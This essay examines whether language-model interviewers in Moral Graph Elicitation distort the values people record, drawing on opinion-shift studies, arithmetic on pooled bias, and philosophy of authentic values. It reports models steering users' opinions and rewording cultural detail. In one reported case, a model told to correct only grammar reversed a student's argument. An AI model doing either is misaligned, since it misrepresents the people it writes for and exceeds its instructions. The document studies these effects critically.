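*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Someone who dislikes standardised tests and has just defended them can relieve the discomfort by deciding that tests aren't so bad. According to *self-perception theory*, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, much as they would infer someone else's. A writer with no firm view sees that they wrote an essay in favour of testing and concludes that they support it. In *biased scanning*, writing about one side brings its reasons to mind, which makes them easier to think of than the other side's when the writer takes the survey, without any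 discomfort or inference.

All three could apply to the father. He might feel uneasy about having praised curiosity while running a strict household, and resolve this by caring less about discipline. He might notice that he just gave the chatbot two examples about curiosity and conclude that curiosity must matter a lot to him. Or the interview may have reminded him of his son's drawings but not the boy's broken promises, so that curiosity seems more important while the drawings are on his mind.

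The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should shift most | People who accept no suggestions | People who learn afterwards that the assistant was biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | People who wrote against their own view | Should shift only if their own words moved towards the model's side | Should shift less, because they can blame the assistant |
| Self-perception | People without a firm view | Should shift only if their own words moved towards the model's side | Should shift less, if they stop treating the essay as their own |
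| Biased scanning | People who thought longest about one side's reasons | Should shift anyway | Should shift about as much, because the reasons are still on their mind |

Biased scanning seems to fit best, because people who accepted no suggestions also shifted, and telling people about the bias afterwards made no difference. One writer interviewed in *Reactive Writers* described a very similar experience. The suggestions had convinced this person that social media had more cons, and "I started thinking less about the pros."

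Self-perception could also explain both results. People who accepted nothing may still have written a more one-sided essay than they would have alone, since people who saw a suggestion on a topic tended to write more about it. Learning about the bias would make people less likely to infer their opinion from the essay only if they believed the bias had affected what they wrote, and most denied that it had. If they regarded the essay as their own work, they had no reason to ignore it when they thought about their opinion.

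Cognitive dissonance has less support as an explanation. People who disagreed with the model tended to reject its suggestions, so relatively few can have ended up defending a position they opposed. Williams-Ceci describes dissonance as making people consciously adjust their stated attitude to match their essay, which is hard to reconcile with how few participants noticed any influence. Dissonance could still matter for the minority who let the model write most of their text.

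Jakesch and colleagues considered two more explanations. The model might have persuaded people with good arguments, but persuasion would probably have moved the posts towards its side gradually, and they leaned that way from the first sentence. This doesn't rule out persuasion, since the first suggestion could have contained a good argument. People might also have deferred to the assistant as an expert. Even when it contradicted them, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise, but their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

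Knowing which explanation is right would be useful, because each implies a different problem for a values interview. If the cause is biased scanning, the father might return to his earlier view within days, as ordinary life reminds him of the broken promises. If it is self-perception, the effect could last longer, because he will remember telling a chatbot that he cares about curiosity.

### Smaller effects, and how long they last

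Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators using the same kind of assistant, and *Reactive Writers* partly reuses their earlier data. Some support comes from outside this group. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Dhillon and colleagues also found that suggestions can influence writers' opinions, especially paragraph-long suggestions, which are about the length of a values card.

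Shorter suggestions may have less effect. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports mixed findings on whether a model's biases pass into co-written text. It cites Baumler and Daumé, whose participants kept writing stereotyped stories even when the model suggested single words that went against the stereotype. But a stereotype absorbed over a lifetime may be harder to change than an opinion about school tests.

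Ordinary conversations with a chatbot sometimes have little effect on people's opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed a motion with a model that took the other side. In the standard version of the conversation, their opinions barely changed, while the model's position moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, mostly towards neutral. Jakesch and colleagues had to keep restating GPT-3's assigned position in its prompts because of the same tendency. Without such reminders, a model's position may shift more than the person's.

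*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) likewise reports no significant overall change in people's attitudes towards self-driving cars after they talked with a chatbot. Most participants moved by at most one point on a seven-point scale. But some of the chatbots adapted their position to the user's. A chatbot that agrees with everyone may make supporters keener and opponents more opposed while the average stays the same. The experiment's exploratory results suggest that some of this reinforcement occurred. In a values interview, it could lead to a card that exaggerates what the father already thinks.

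Neither of the two large autocomplete studies tested whether the shift lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary. They later explained the experiment to participants and gave them a balanced overview of the arguments about social media.

The best test of whether changes in people's views last used conversation instead of co-writing, but it measured something closer to values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version reasoned from moral rules that no one may break, and the other from whatever does the most good overall. The researchers used the participants' judgements to score separately how much each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences.

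Each version of the chatbot raised people's scores for its own kind of reasoning and left their other score about the same. After the discussions, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 on the rules score and 0.98 on the consequences score, both large effects. Two weeks later, with no further contact with the chatbot, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the change in moral leanings also carried over to people's judgements of social and political policies.

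Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that people had internalised the principles may be too strong, because the later test used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot. Some participants may have remembered their verdicts without having adopted the principle behind them. The first experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, though retesting alone can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions. Exposure was also much heavier than in an MGE interview, with participants exchanging an average of about 50 messages with a chatbot that defended one moral theory throughout.

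Even so, two weeks is a long time for an effect of this size to last. The effect lasted longer than in the choice blindness experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, where about half of the change in political opinions had disappeared after one week.

How long a shift lasts hardly affects the father's card, because MGE participants approve their cards within minutes of the interview. If the shift disappeared by the next morning, his values would be back to what they were, but the card would already be in the moral graph.

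### From opinions to value statements

None of these experiments involved a values interview, and the results don't carry over directly.

The researchers steered their models deliberately, and doing so took effort. Nobody tells MGE's chatbot to prefer curiosity to discipline, so any push towards one value is likely to be weaker and less consistent than in the autocomplete experiments. But its instructions do favour some kinds of answer over others. The chatbot responds to the father's rule about the computer with another question, but it can draft a card from his remark about his son's eyes lighting up. He could learn from this which kinds of answer lead to a card, even though the chatbot hasn't been steered towards any view on homework. An unsteered model's drafts can also lean towards particular views, which matters most when a project pools many people's statements.

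The timing also differs, because autocomplete interrupts people while they are still forming a sentence, whereas an interviewer waits until the father has finished typing. The card arrives only at the end, as a complete text for him to read. In that respect it is more like the list of arguments about testing, which had a weaker effect than the assistant. The earlier part of the interview is more like co-writing, because the chatbot supplies a summary or a question and the father adds his own stories. So if an MGE interview changes what people value, the questions and summaries may well contribute more than the card does.

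The experiments on finished drafts don't show whether reading a card changes anyone's mind. Röttger and colleagues measured readers' impressions of the writers, not whether the writers' opinions changed. The heavy chatbot users studied by Abdulhai and colleagues may have handed in neutral essays without changing their opinions.

The biggest difference may be what the researchers measured. An opinion on testing is measured as a single number, which can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone who cares about fairness to poor children might move half a point towards supporting testing after reading that tests reveal talent that teachers overlook. Their values card would show the same concern for fairness before and after.

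Conversely, the father's opinion about homework could stay the same while the list on his card changed completely, which is more worrying for MGE. The list depends directly on which considerations come to mind during the interview. The *Reactive Writers* sessions are most relevant here, because people with different assistants wrote about different topics.

There is a little evidence that this happens when people write about themselves. The US National Science Foundation's repository page for *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, also summarises an experiment in which 200 people introduced themselves to others. The researchers trained their assistant to favour suggestions about interests, work or hospitality, and the results suggest that this may have changed what people chose to say.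 People who talk about their job because the assistant brought it up don't necessarily care more about it. But someone who turned those introductions into values cards would have recorded different values for the same people, depending on which assistant each person got.

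## Do the errors cancel when many people's statements are pooled?

The father's card may overstate how much he values curiosity, but he is only one participant in 500, and another parent's card may understate how much that parent values it. A project that wants to know what the public values can pool the statements to balance out random errors. Pooling doesn't remove errors that lean in the same direction, which are likely if one language model drafts everybody's statement.

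### A worked example

Suppose parents say how a chatbot should advise on homework, on a scale from 0 (rely only on discipline) to 100 (rely only on curiosity). A language model drafts each parent's statement and pulls it somewhat towards what the model would have written by default. As a formula:

*statement = (1 − k) × own view + k × model's view + noise*

The number k is the model's share of the statement. If k is 0, the model adds nothing of its own, and if k is 1, every parent gets the same statement apart from noise. Noise means errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, such as a misread answer.

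Suppose the parents' own views average 40 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of them lie between 20 and 60. The model's view is 70 and k is 0.2. The average statement is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46. Before noise is added, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.8 × 20 = 16, because every statement has moved a fifth of the way from the parent's own view towards 70.

Noise can easily distort a single statement more than the model does. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 12, it typically shifts the average of 500 statements by only about half a point (12 divided by the square root of 500), and the average of 50,000 parents' statements by about a twentieth of a point. The model shifts the average by six points however many people take part.

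The standard error is how far a sample's average typically falls from the population's average by chance. For 500 statements with a spread of 16, it is about 0.7, so the six-point error is more than eight times as large. Researchers would report 46 with a margin of error far too small to include 40, and adding participants would make them more confident in that figure. The statements alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because parents whose own views averaged 46 with a spread of 16 would have produced the same results.

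Now suppose the parents belong to two groups of equal size, whose own views average 30 and 50.

| | Own views | Drafted statements |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 40 | 46 |
| First group | 30 | 38 |
| Second group | 50 | 54 |
| Gap between the groups | 20 | 16 |

The gap has fallen by a fifth, so the groups appear to agree more, though neither has learned anything from the other. The first group has also moved twice as far as the second because it started further from the model's view. If the model's view had been 40, the average would have been correct, but the gap would still have shrunk to 16.

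The same arithmetic applies to how often an item appears on values cards, although each card is a list rather than a number. Suppose 10% of parents would mention moments when their child's eyes light up. If the model adds such a line to a fifth of the remaining cards and those parents leave it in, the line appears on 28% of cards, and nearly two thirds of those lines came from the model. The proportional increase is largest for lines that few people would have thought of themselves.

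The formula gives everyone the same k, though a parent with a firm view would probably correct more of the draft. Nobody has measured k for values cards. If k were 0.02, the error in the average would be 0.6 points, too small to matter in a sample of 500.

### Do models lean when nobody steers them?

Nobody told MGE's chatbot to take a side, so pooling people's statements is a problem for its developers only if a model without such instructions has leanings of its own and these influence what people write.

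The best evidence about which values an ordinary model favours comes from real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of February 2025, and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. They then used Claude to label the values in each one. The labels included 3,307 different AI values, but just five (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) accounted for nearly 24% of all appearances of AI values. Helpfulness appeared as an AI value in 23.4% of conversations, while the users' most common value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8%.

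Part of this contrast comes from how Huang and colleagues counted values. They included values that Claude's replies only implied, but to protect privacy they counted users' values only if users stated them. Helpfulness is also part of an assistant's job, and a model that tries to be thorough won't necessarily write thoroughness into a father's card.

Claude's behaviour in personal conversations is more relevant to a values interview. Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice. In 6.6% of conversations, it acknowledged what the user cared about but steered them towards a different perspective. It did this disproportionately often when people talked about mental health or relationships. An interviewer with the same habit could turn a parent's remark about obedience into one about communication. A model can also lean one way because it misjudges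 people, as when the model Yun and colleagues studied overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether such leanings get into people's writing. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks off. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had considered telling the model to give American suggestions, but in a trial it did so without being told.

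Indians and Americans wrote more alike when they had AI suggestions. The average similarity in meaning between an Indian's text and an American's rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a measure where 1 is the maximum. AI moved Indians' texts towards what Americans wrote alone more than it moved Americans' texts towards what Indians wrote alone, though both effects were small. Agarwal and colleagues also trained software to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the e-mails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above chance.

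The suggestions seem to have changed how people described their choices more than what they chose. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas barely rose, from three in 24 to five in 36. Many ignored the suggestion and kept typing until the model suggested the festival they had in mind. But Indians who wrote about Diwali with the suggestions wrote more generically. One person writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps, while another, writing with AI, mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

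The model made a similar change in the abortion interview when it replaced the woman's mention of the Bible with "religious texts". A reader who saw only "family gatherings" or "religious texts" would think that people from different traditions had more in common than they do. But GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had supplied an Indian context, and an interviewer receives much more information about a person than autocomplete does, so the lean could be weaker in an MGE interview.

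Other experiments have found that AI makes different people's work more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another, and Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model converged as a group, though each felt more productive. This would be hard for MGE's participants to notice because each checks their own card, and a card can be an improvement for its owner even if the whole set becomes less varied.

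### Would another company's model lean the other way?

The evidence suggests that models from different companies often lean the same way, so a project can't rely on using several of them to cancel out their leanings.

Abdulhai and colleagues had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had also revised the essays themselves, before ChatGPT existed. The students' revisions were small and changed the essays' meaning in many directions. The models' revisions were larger, and all three models moved the essays in a common direction, generally towards support for self-driving cars. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready, since the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Anthropic's model, instructed to correct only the grammar, wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*.

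*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by models from five companies with 1,039 short opinion pieces from 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wrote that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued this, while others wrote about religious purification or learning to accept that life is messy.

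This comparison probably exaggerates how much the models differ from the general public. The newspaper invited its contributors, presumably in part because they would disagree, and Kim and colleagues counted only one representative argument per model. Their second test is fairer and closer to a values interview. They gave each model a human writer's main argument, short biography and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. In debates where several people shared the same main argument, 41% of the human writers' supporting reasons were unique. When one model wrote for different people, an average of 18.4% were unique.

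So even a model that knows a person's position tends to give reasons it would also give for others. A card's list consists of such details. The models' reasons were also more general and more hedged, while people more often named a specific case or remedy. This test covered only 16 debates, though, and MGE's chatbot can ask people for their reasons instead of inventing them.

Training is one possible cause. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators of writing, including two trained on human preferences, and all six tended to rate essays with common arguments above those with rare ones. Companies that train their models on similar preferences could end up with models that favour similar arguments.

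Some claims overstate how alike models are. Jiang and colleagues, who named this similarity the "Artificial Hivemind", reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers fell into just two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found 37 different metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They point out that software that measures similarity will rate two answers to the same question as alike even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

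But much of the problem for pooling remains despite the criticism. In the new test, 80.5% of the answers still compared time to a river, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. Pairs of answers in the original data also passed the threshold two to three times as often as their comparison pairs. It is unclear how much people would differ from the models, since neither team asked people for a metaphor, and many might well say "river" too.

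Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different instructions reliably make a model's answers more varied. But even when Kim and colleagues asked for essays as varied as possible, each model's essays covered only about half of the human writers' distinct main arguments, and those of all five models together covered 73.9%. The combined essays included nearly every argument that several people had made, but only about two thirds of those made by only one person. A project that used several companies' models would still tend to lose unusual views.

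### Who writes the stories that participants judge?

Klingefjord and colleagues don't average the cards in MGE because they want to find the wisest values rather than the typical ones. Instead, they ask participants which values are wiser, which could correct a bias in the cards. If the model has written too many cards about curiosity, participants can still say that discipline is wiser, although the model also writes what they read before they judge.

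The errors start with the contexts, the short phrases that describe when one value is wiser than another. The context for discipline and curiosity was "When motivation is an issue". This favours curiosity because it describes the boy's refusal to do homework as a lack of interest. "When a child breaks an agreement" would fit many of the same evenings but favour discipline. Participants see the context when they vote but don't choose it.

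GPT-4 then wrote a story in steps. It first wrote that both values were "really about" achievement and personal growth. Next it wrote that the person had come to understand that curiosity can drive both more powerfully than discipline alone. It then reinterpreted the items on the discipline card in terms of curiosity, and finally turned all this into a first-person story. The narrator sticks to routines and feels exhausted and uninspired until a chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy research, with no need for discipline.

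Participants who read this story would find it hard to deny that the narrator became wiser, since the narrator was miserable before and is happy now. A model could just as easily write the opposite story, about someone who chased every new interest, finished nothing, and learned from a music teacher that daily practice keeps an interest alive. If participants would call that person wiser too, their votes are responses to the story and don't show which value they consider wiser.

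Klingefjord and colleagues use stories because their definition of wisdom is hard to apply to two cards alone, and because deliberative democracy also expects citizens to discuss an issue and hear reasons before they vote. They acknowledge that model bias could affect the stories and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest instead using real stories from participants' interviews, which would at least come from many different people.

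Random error is a problem at this stage too. The 500 participants each judged three stories, giving about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 on average for each of the 100 links in the final graph. With 15 voters and evenly divided opinion, chance typically shifts the result by about 13 percentage points. The developers partly protect against this by dropping links on which people disagree a lot, but a link still passes that test if its story persuades nearly everyone.

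With PageRank, a single vote can then change the scores of several cards. In its usual form, each card starts with the same amount and passes 85% of its score to the cards that voters judged wiser, divided equally among them. Suppose voters judge card B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and D wiser than C. If A scores 1, then B scores 1.85, C scores 2.57 and D scores 3.19, so D wins. Now suppose that a differently written story had led voters to judge B wiser than C, with the other two judgments unchanged. B would win with 2.28, and D would fall to 1.43 even though voters still judged it wiser than C.

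Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, then following the referrals. Their main evidence that it works is "Informed Autonomy", the most common card among people who had had or considered an abortion. As votes came in, the card rose to the top by PageRank score but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They take this as a sign that PageRank finds expertise that a simple count would miss. That may be right, but referrals are useful because the people giving them judge independently. In MGE, one model wrote the case for every card, so a preference for autonomy in that model could also have helped this card to the top.

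### Did Republicans and Democrats really agree?

The developers claim that MGE brings political opponents together. In its report on the case study, the Meaning Alignment Institute writes that Republicans and Democrats brought up slightly different values in the interviews but often agreed that a third value was wiser than either side's. Of 71 possible links with enough votes, the developers removed only two because people disagreed about which value was wiser.

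The institute's explanation is that people share more values than their slogans suggest. It points out that the World Values Survey asks some 60,000 people around the world whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but not what good things they think science or faith protects. Two people who answer differently might both want a child to have wise adults to turn to. The MGE question is also easier to agree on than abortion itself, since it is only about what a chatbot should take into account.

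The other explanation is that the same chatbot drafted both sides' statements. Republicans and Democrats would then resemble the two groups in the worked example, whose statements were closer together than their views. MGE's instructions make this more likely, because they require the chatbot to look beneath a slogan for something more widely relatable. In a footnote, the Meaning Alignment Institute adds that a rule doesn't always have a value beneath it, and that when it doesn't, the chatbot tends to find "something else that really matters to the user". The user may sincerely hold that value, but it's no longer the reason for their position. Two opponents could agree on such a value and still disagree as much as before about the original issue.

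The institute's check on cross-party agreement is also weak. The institute searched the data for cases in which a Republican voted for one value, a Democrat voted for another, and both judged the same third value wiser. As described, each case needs only one person from each party, so with hundreds of voters and only 85 cards, some would turn up by chance.

Republicans endorsed their values even more strongly than Democrats did, which counts against the idea that a common drafter biases everyone's statements in the same direction. If the model had pulled everyone towards a liberal position, Republicans' statements should have moved further from their own views, like those of the first group in the example, and Republicans should have been less satisfied. But this assumes that people notice when a draft departs from their views, and the experiments on altered answers and AI-written paragraphs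 give little reason to think they do. It also assumes that the model leans left on these questions, whereas a lean towards mild, agreeable wording could please both sides equally.

Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but how much each contributes can't be determined from the published results. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning Republicans and Democrats to one of two versions of the chatbot, one inclined towards duty and tradition and the other towards autonomy and self-discovery, and having the same version write the contexts and stories. If the parties share values despite their different slogans, both versions should produce roughly the same winning cards. If the drafter causes the agreement, the parties should still agree within each version, but the winning values should differ between versions.

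Researchers would need to look at *what* people agree on, because the gap between the groups wouldn't reveal the drafter's influence. In the example, the two groups' statements average 38 and 54 when the model's view is 70, and 28 and 44 when it is 20. The gap is 16 both times, but the overall average falls from 46 to 36. A 50-point change in the model's view has moved the statements by 10 points, which gives the k of 0.2. Two ordinary models from different companies might not work for this test, since they could lean the same way and produce the same winners for that reason alone.

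The developers could also test their explanation with the transcripts they already have. Late in an interview, after the slogans, participants describe their choices in their own words. Researchers could train software to tell Republicans from Democrats by those answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did with Indians and Americans, and then see how well similar software does with the cards. If the parties already sound alike in the late answers, that supports the developers' explanation, although the chatbot's questions will have influenced those answers too. If the answers differ by party but the cards don't, the agreement arose when the model wrote the cards.

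## Is a value less a person's own because a model suggested the wording?

Even if the model influenced which values Republicans and Democrats agreed on, a person read and endorsed each of those cards. On some views of what a value is, endorsing the card makes the value theirs, even if the model suggested the wording. On other views, the card was already true or false of them before they read it.

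A swimming teacher might tell the chatbot that rules matter, but be unable to say much more when it asks what good the rules protect. The chatbot then has to choose an interpretation. It could draft a card called "Fairness to those who follow them", which lists people who kept to a rule to their own disadvantage, or one called "Safety for the vulnerable", which lists the people who would get hurt first if nobody enforced the rule.

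These cards can lead to different decisions. Suppose a strong swimmer asks to skip the test the other children had to pass before using the deep end. Fairness is a reason to refuse, but safety may not be. If the whole class agrees to ignore the ban on running, nobody gains an unfair advantage, but the smallest children could still get hurt.

If the teacher would approve whichever card she saw first, we can't tell from her approval which value she held. The problem is milder when only some people are like her. Suppose half of the people who say "rules matter" care about fairness and half about safety, and all of them see the fairness card. If 95% of the fairness half and 90% of the safety half approve it, then 51% of those who approve cared about fairness beforehand (95 out of every 185), hardly more than the original 50%. If only 30% of the safety half approved, the figure would be 76%.

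### A value that was there all along

The simplest view is that the teacher's values exist before the interview and the card either matches them or doesn't. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter on measuring values, calls this "an article of faith" among people who study values and attitudes. They assume that careful questions bring out opinions people already hold, without adding to them.

This view doesn't require people to be able to state their values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt points out that someone can want a thing without being aware of it, or even while believing they don't. So a card could be accurate even if the teacher would never have come up with it.

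If she cares about fairness and not especially about safety, she makes a mistake by approving the safety card. A method that leads her to do so is faulty because it records what was suggested to her instead of what she values. If she cares about both, she can approve either card without making a mistake, but the card records only one of her values, and the missing one could determine what happens to the strong swimmer.

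MGE's developers often write as though they were discovering values. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the chatbot looks for an "underlying value", and reports that people felt the cards represented what they care about even better than their earlier answers did. The survey results published with this claim don't include a direct comparison by participants between the card and their own first answer, which would be needed to make the claim good evidence of discovery.

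### A value made in answering

In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published a paper on eliciting values whose title includes the question "Is there anything in there?" He described a range of possible answers. At one extreme, people have a value ready for any clearly worded question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out everything else when asked. In between, they have stable views that give them a start on a new question but don't settle it.

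Some evidence that people work out their answers on the spot comes from gambling experiments. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. If they had been reporting a stored preference, choosing and pricing should have ranked the bets the same way. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the method of asking partly determines the result.

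A swimming teacher has thought about rules much more than most people have thought about odd bets, so this evidence may not apply to her. But Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019) make a similar argument about complex and unfamiliar issues in *Poorly Thought-Out Values*, a chapter first published in the 1980s. They write that when people don't know what they want, small changes in a question's wording can markedly affect the values they express. Researchers can't avoid this by asking more neutrally, because they have to ask in some way. The chapter recommends an interactive procedure in which the interviewer admits to helping people create their values as well as state them. Even with great care, basic inconsistencies may remain unresolved.

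If the teacher had nothing more specific in mind than "rules matter", neither card contradicts anything she held, and her willingness to accept either card doesn't mean that one misrepresents her. Someone would misrepresent her by later reporting that she valued safety without mentioning the chatbot's part in it.

Some constructions are still better than others. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discuss surveys that ask what people would pay to protect something, such as a wetland, and note that context can bias the answers. They propose that researchers think of themselves as architects who help people build a defensible statement of value, instead of archaeologists who dig one up. By that standard, showing the teacher only one card is a weakness of MGE. An architect with a vague client would normally show more than one plan and explain what living in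 each would be like.

This view also does not make it pointless to ask the public. *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997), a progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, starts from a growing demand for thoughtful public input to environmental decisions.

The extreme form of the construction view is hard to believe, though. Participants in Yun's study rated portraits drawn from their own chats far higher than portraits of someone with opposite values, which they couldn't have done with nothing already in mind to compare them with. Fischhoff's middle position fits the teacher better. She probably has firm reactions to particular children and rules, but has never had to decide whether fairness or safety explains them.

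### A value that changes when someone puts it into words

MGE takes its definition of a value from Charles Taylor, who holds neither of these views. In his essay "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man", Taylor rejects the idea that our words for feelings just label feelings we already have. A person who learns a richer vocabulary for emotions often develops a richer emotional life, and a powerful novel can show readers an emotion they hadn't been aware of. But he also rejects the idea that thinking makes it so. We can't force just any new description on ourselves, and even when we gladly accept one, other people may rightly judge it inauthentic or wrong-headed.

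Taylor argues that when people try to say what matters to them, they start from a sense that is confused or only half formed, and the words they find partly shape it. He calls this articulation and contrasts it with ordinary description, such as calling a table brown, which leaves the table as it was.

Taylor's example is a man who is trying to eat less cream cake. He sees this as a matter of dignity until somebody persuades him that the question is which choice would bring more satisfaction overall. He still wants to eat less cake, but he is no longer fighting for his self-respect, so Taylor concludes that the desire itself has changed. The change was real even though another person suggested the new interpretation.

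A drafted card could change what the swimming teacher values. If she accepts "Safety for the vulnerable", she may start to watch the smallest child at the edge of the pool. After a month of this, rules could really be about safety for her, even if they weren't when she approved the card.

On Taylor's view, the teacher could honestly accept either card, because "Rules matter" may express a vague concern that both partly capture. But an articulation can be wrong, and Taylor suggests checking it against particular cases, especially those in which our present values recommend something that worries us. The teacher could imagine letting the strong swimmer skip the test. If that seems outrageous to her even though nobody would be in danger, the safety card leaves out something she cares about, however pleased she was with it. If she would approve either card at first but only the fairness card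 holds up in such cases, her readiness to accept the safety card was a mistake. If both hold up, she may have found two good ways to express one concern, or discovered that she has two concerns.

Taylor thinks people's deepest values are the hardest for them to be clear about and the most open to distortion. Re-examining them takes discipline and time, and it is much easier to adopt the formulations common in one's society. A language model can supply those formulations fluently and immediately. A short MGE session gives people enough time to recognise an attractive phrase, but not to check over several weeks whether it still seems right to them.

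Taylor also has doubts about treating agreement as data. Political scientists often ask people whether they agree with a list of statements, and they can record the answers without any dispute about interpretation. But he points out that whoever chose the statements relied on their own understanding of the people being asked, and the answers don't show that this understanding was right. In MGE, the chatbot has to understand the teacher before it can write her card, and an exact count of approvals doesn't show whether it did.

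### Does approving a value make it one's own?

One could try to sidestep all this by saying that a value is the teacher's if she stands behind it, wherever it came from.

Frankfurt's work offers the best-known basis for that claim. In a 1971 paper, he argues that people differ from other animals in caring about which of their desires move them to act. He imagines two drug addicts who each want both to take the drug and to refrain from taking it. One doesn't care which desire moves him to act, while the other hates his addiction and wants to be moved by the desire to refrain. Frankfurt says this unwilling addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own by identifying with it, which is why the addict can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will.

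Suppose the teacher is drawn to both fairness and safety. If she wants fairness to guide her when the strong swimmer asks for an exception, fairness is more truly hers. Frankfurt later held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire. On that view, a chatbot's suggestion would make a value no less hers than a parent's would.

But approving a card isn't always identification in this sense. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, but doesn't want to act on it. The father in the homework example could similarly like the idea of being drawn to curiosity without wanting it to determine what happens at homework time. Frankfurt adds that people who want a desire to move them to act must already have that desire. So by his account, approving a card about curiosity can't make it the father's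 own if he never cared about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes one difficulty for theories like Frankfurt's, which is that "identifying" with something can mean either acknowledging it as part of oneself or approving of it. Acknowledgment is too weak a test of what is authentically ours, since an addict can acknowledge his craving, and approval is too strong, since we aren't proud of plenty of things that are authentically ours. The father might care a great deal about obedience and be slightly ashamed of it. He would then reject an accurate card about obedience and accept a more flattering one. A project that relies on approval may therefore collect the values people would like to have instead of the ones they do have.

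The other difficulty is that someone who can manipulate a person's desires can presumably also manipulate the person's judgement of those desires. It seems we would then need a further judgement to check that one, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that once a person identifies decisively with a desire, no further question remains. That may stop the regress, but it doesn't deal with manipulation, because successful manipulation can leave people feeling quite decided. Most of those who wrote with a biased autocomplete assistant denied that it had influenced their thinking, and they would presumably have said they stood behind their opinions.

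Taylor disagrees with Frankfurt at a more basic level. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) explains that Taylor adopted Frankfurt's idea that people evaluate their own desires, but asked whether a desire is worthy, not just whether the person wants to have it. When we judge something noble or base, we use a standard whose validity doesn't come from our own choices.

Taylor defends this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France who must either join the Resistance or stay with his ailing mother. Sartre thinks only the young man's choice can settle the matter. Taylor replies that if choosing gave the two claims on him their force, he could end his dilemma at any moment by declaring that one no longer applied, but he can't, because both already bind him.

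This is awkward for MGE, which borrows its idea of a value from Taylor but relies on the participant's approval to establish that a card is right. On Taylor's account, even sincere approval isn't enough to establish that.

The philosopher John Christman tried to repair the endorsement theory by taking a person's history into account. He asks whether the person would feel alienated from a value if they reflected on how they came to hold it. Feeling alienated means wanting to disown the value or experiencing it as imposed, which is stronger than lacking enthusiasm for it. The reflection must also be free of distorting influences, such as hypnosis or fear.

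To apply Christman's test to the teacher, somebody would have to tell her that she gave a vague answer, and that the chatbot suggested safety but could just as well have suggested fairness. She might then say she isn't sure the card is hers. Or she might say she doesn't mind, because the card describes something she does value. If she still says so after thinking it over, the value passes the test, even though the model suggested every word of it.

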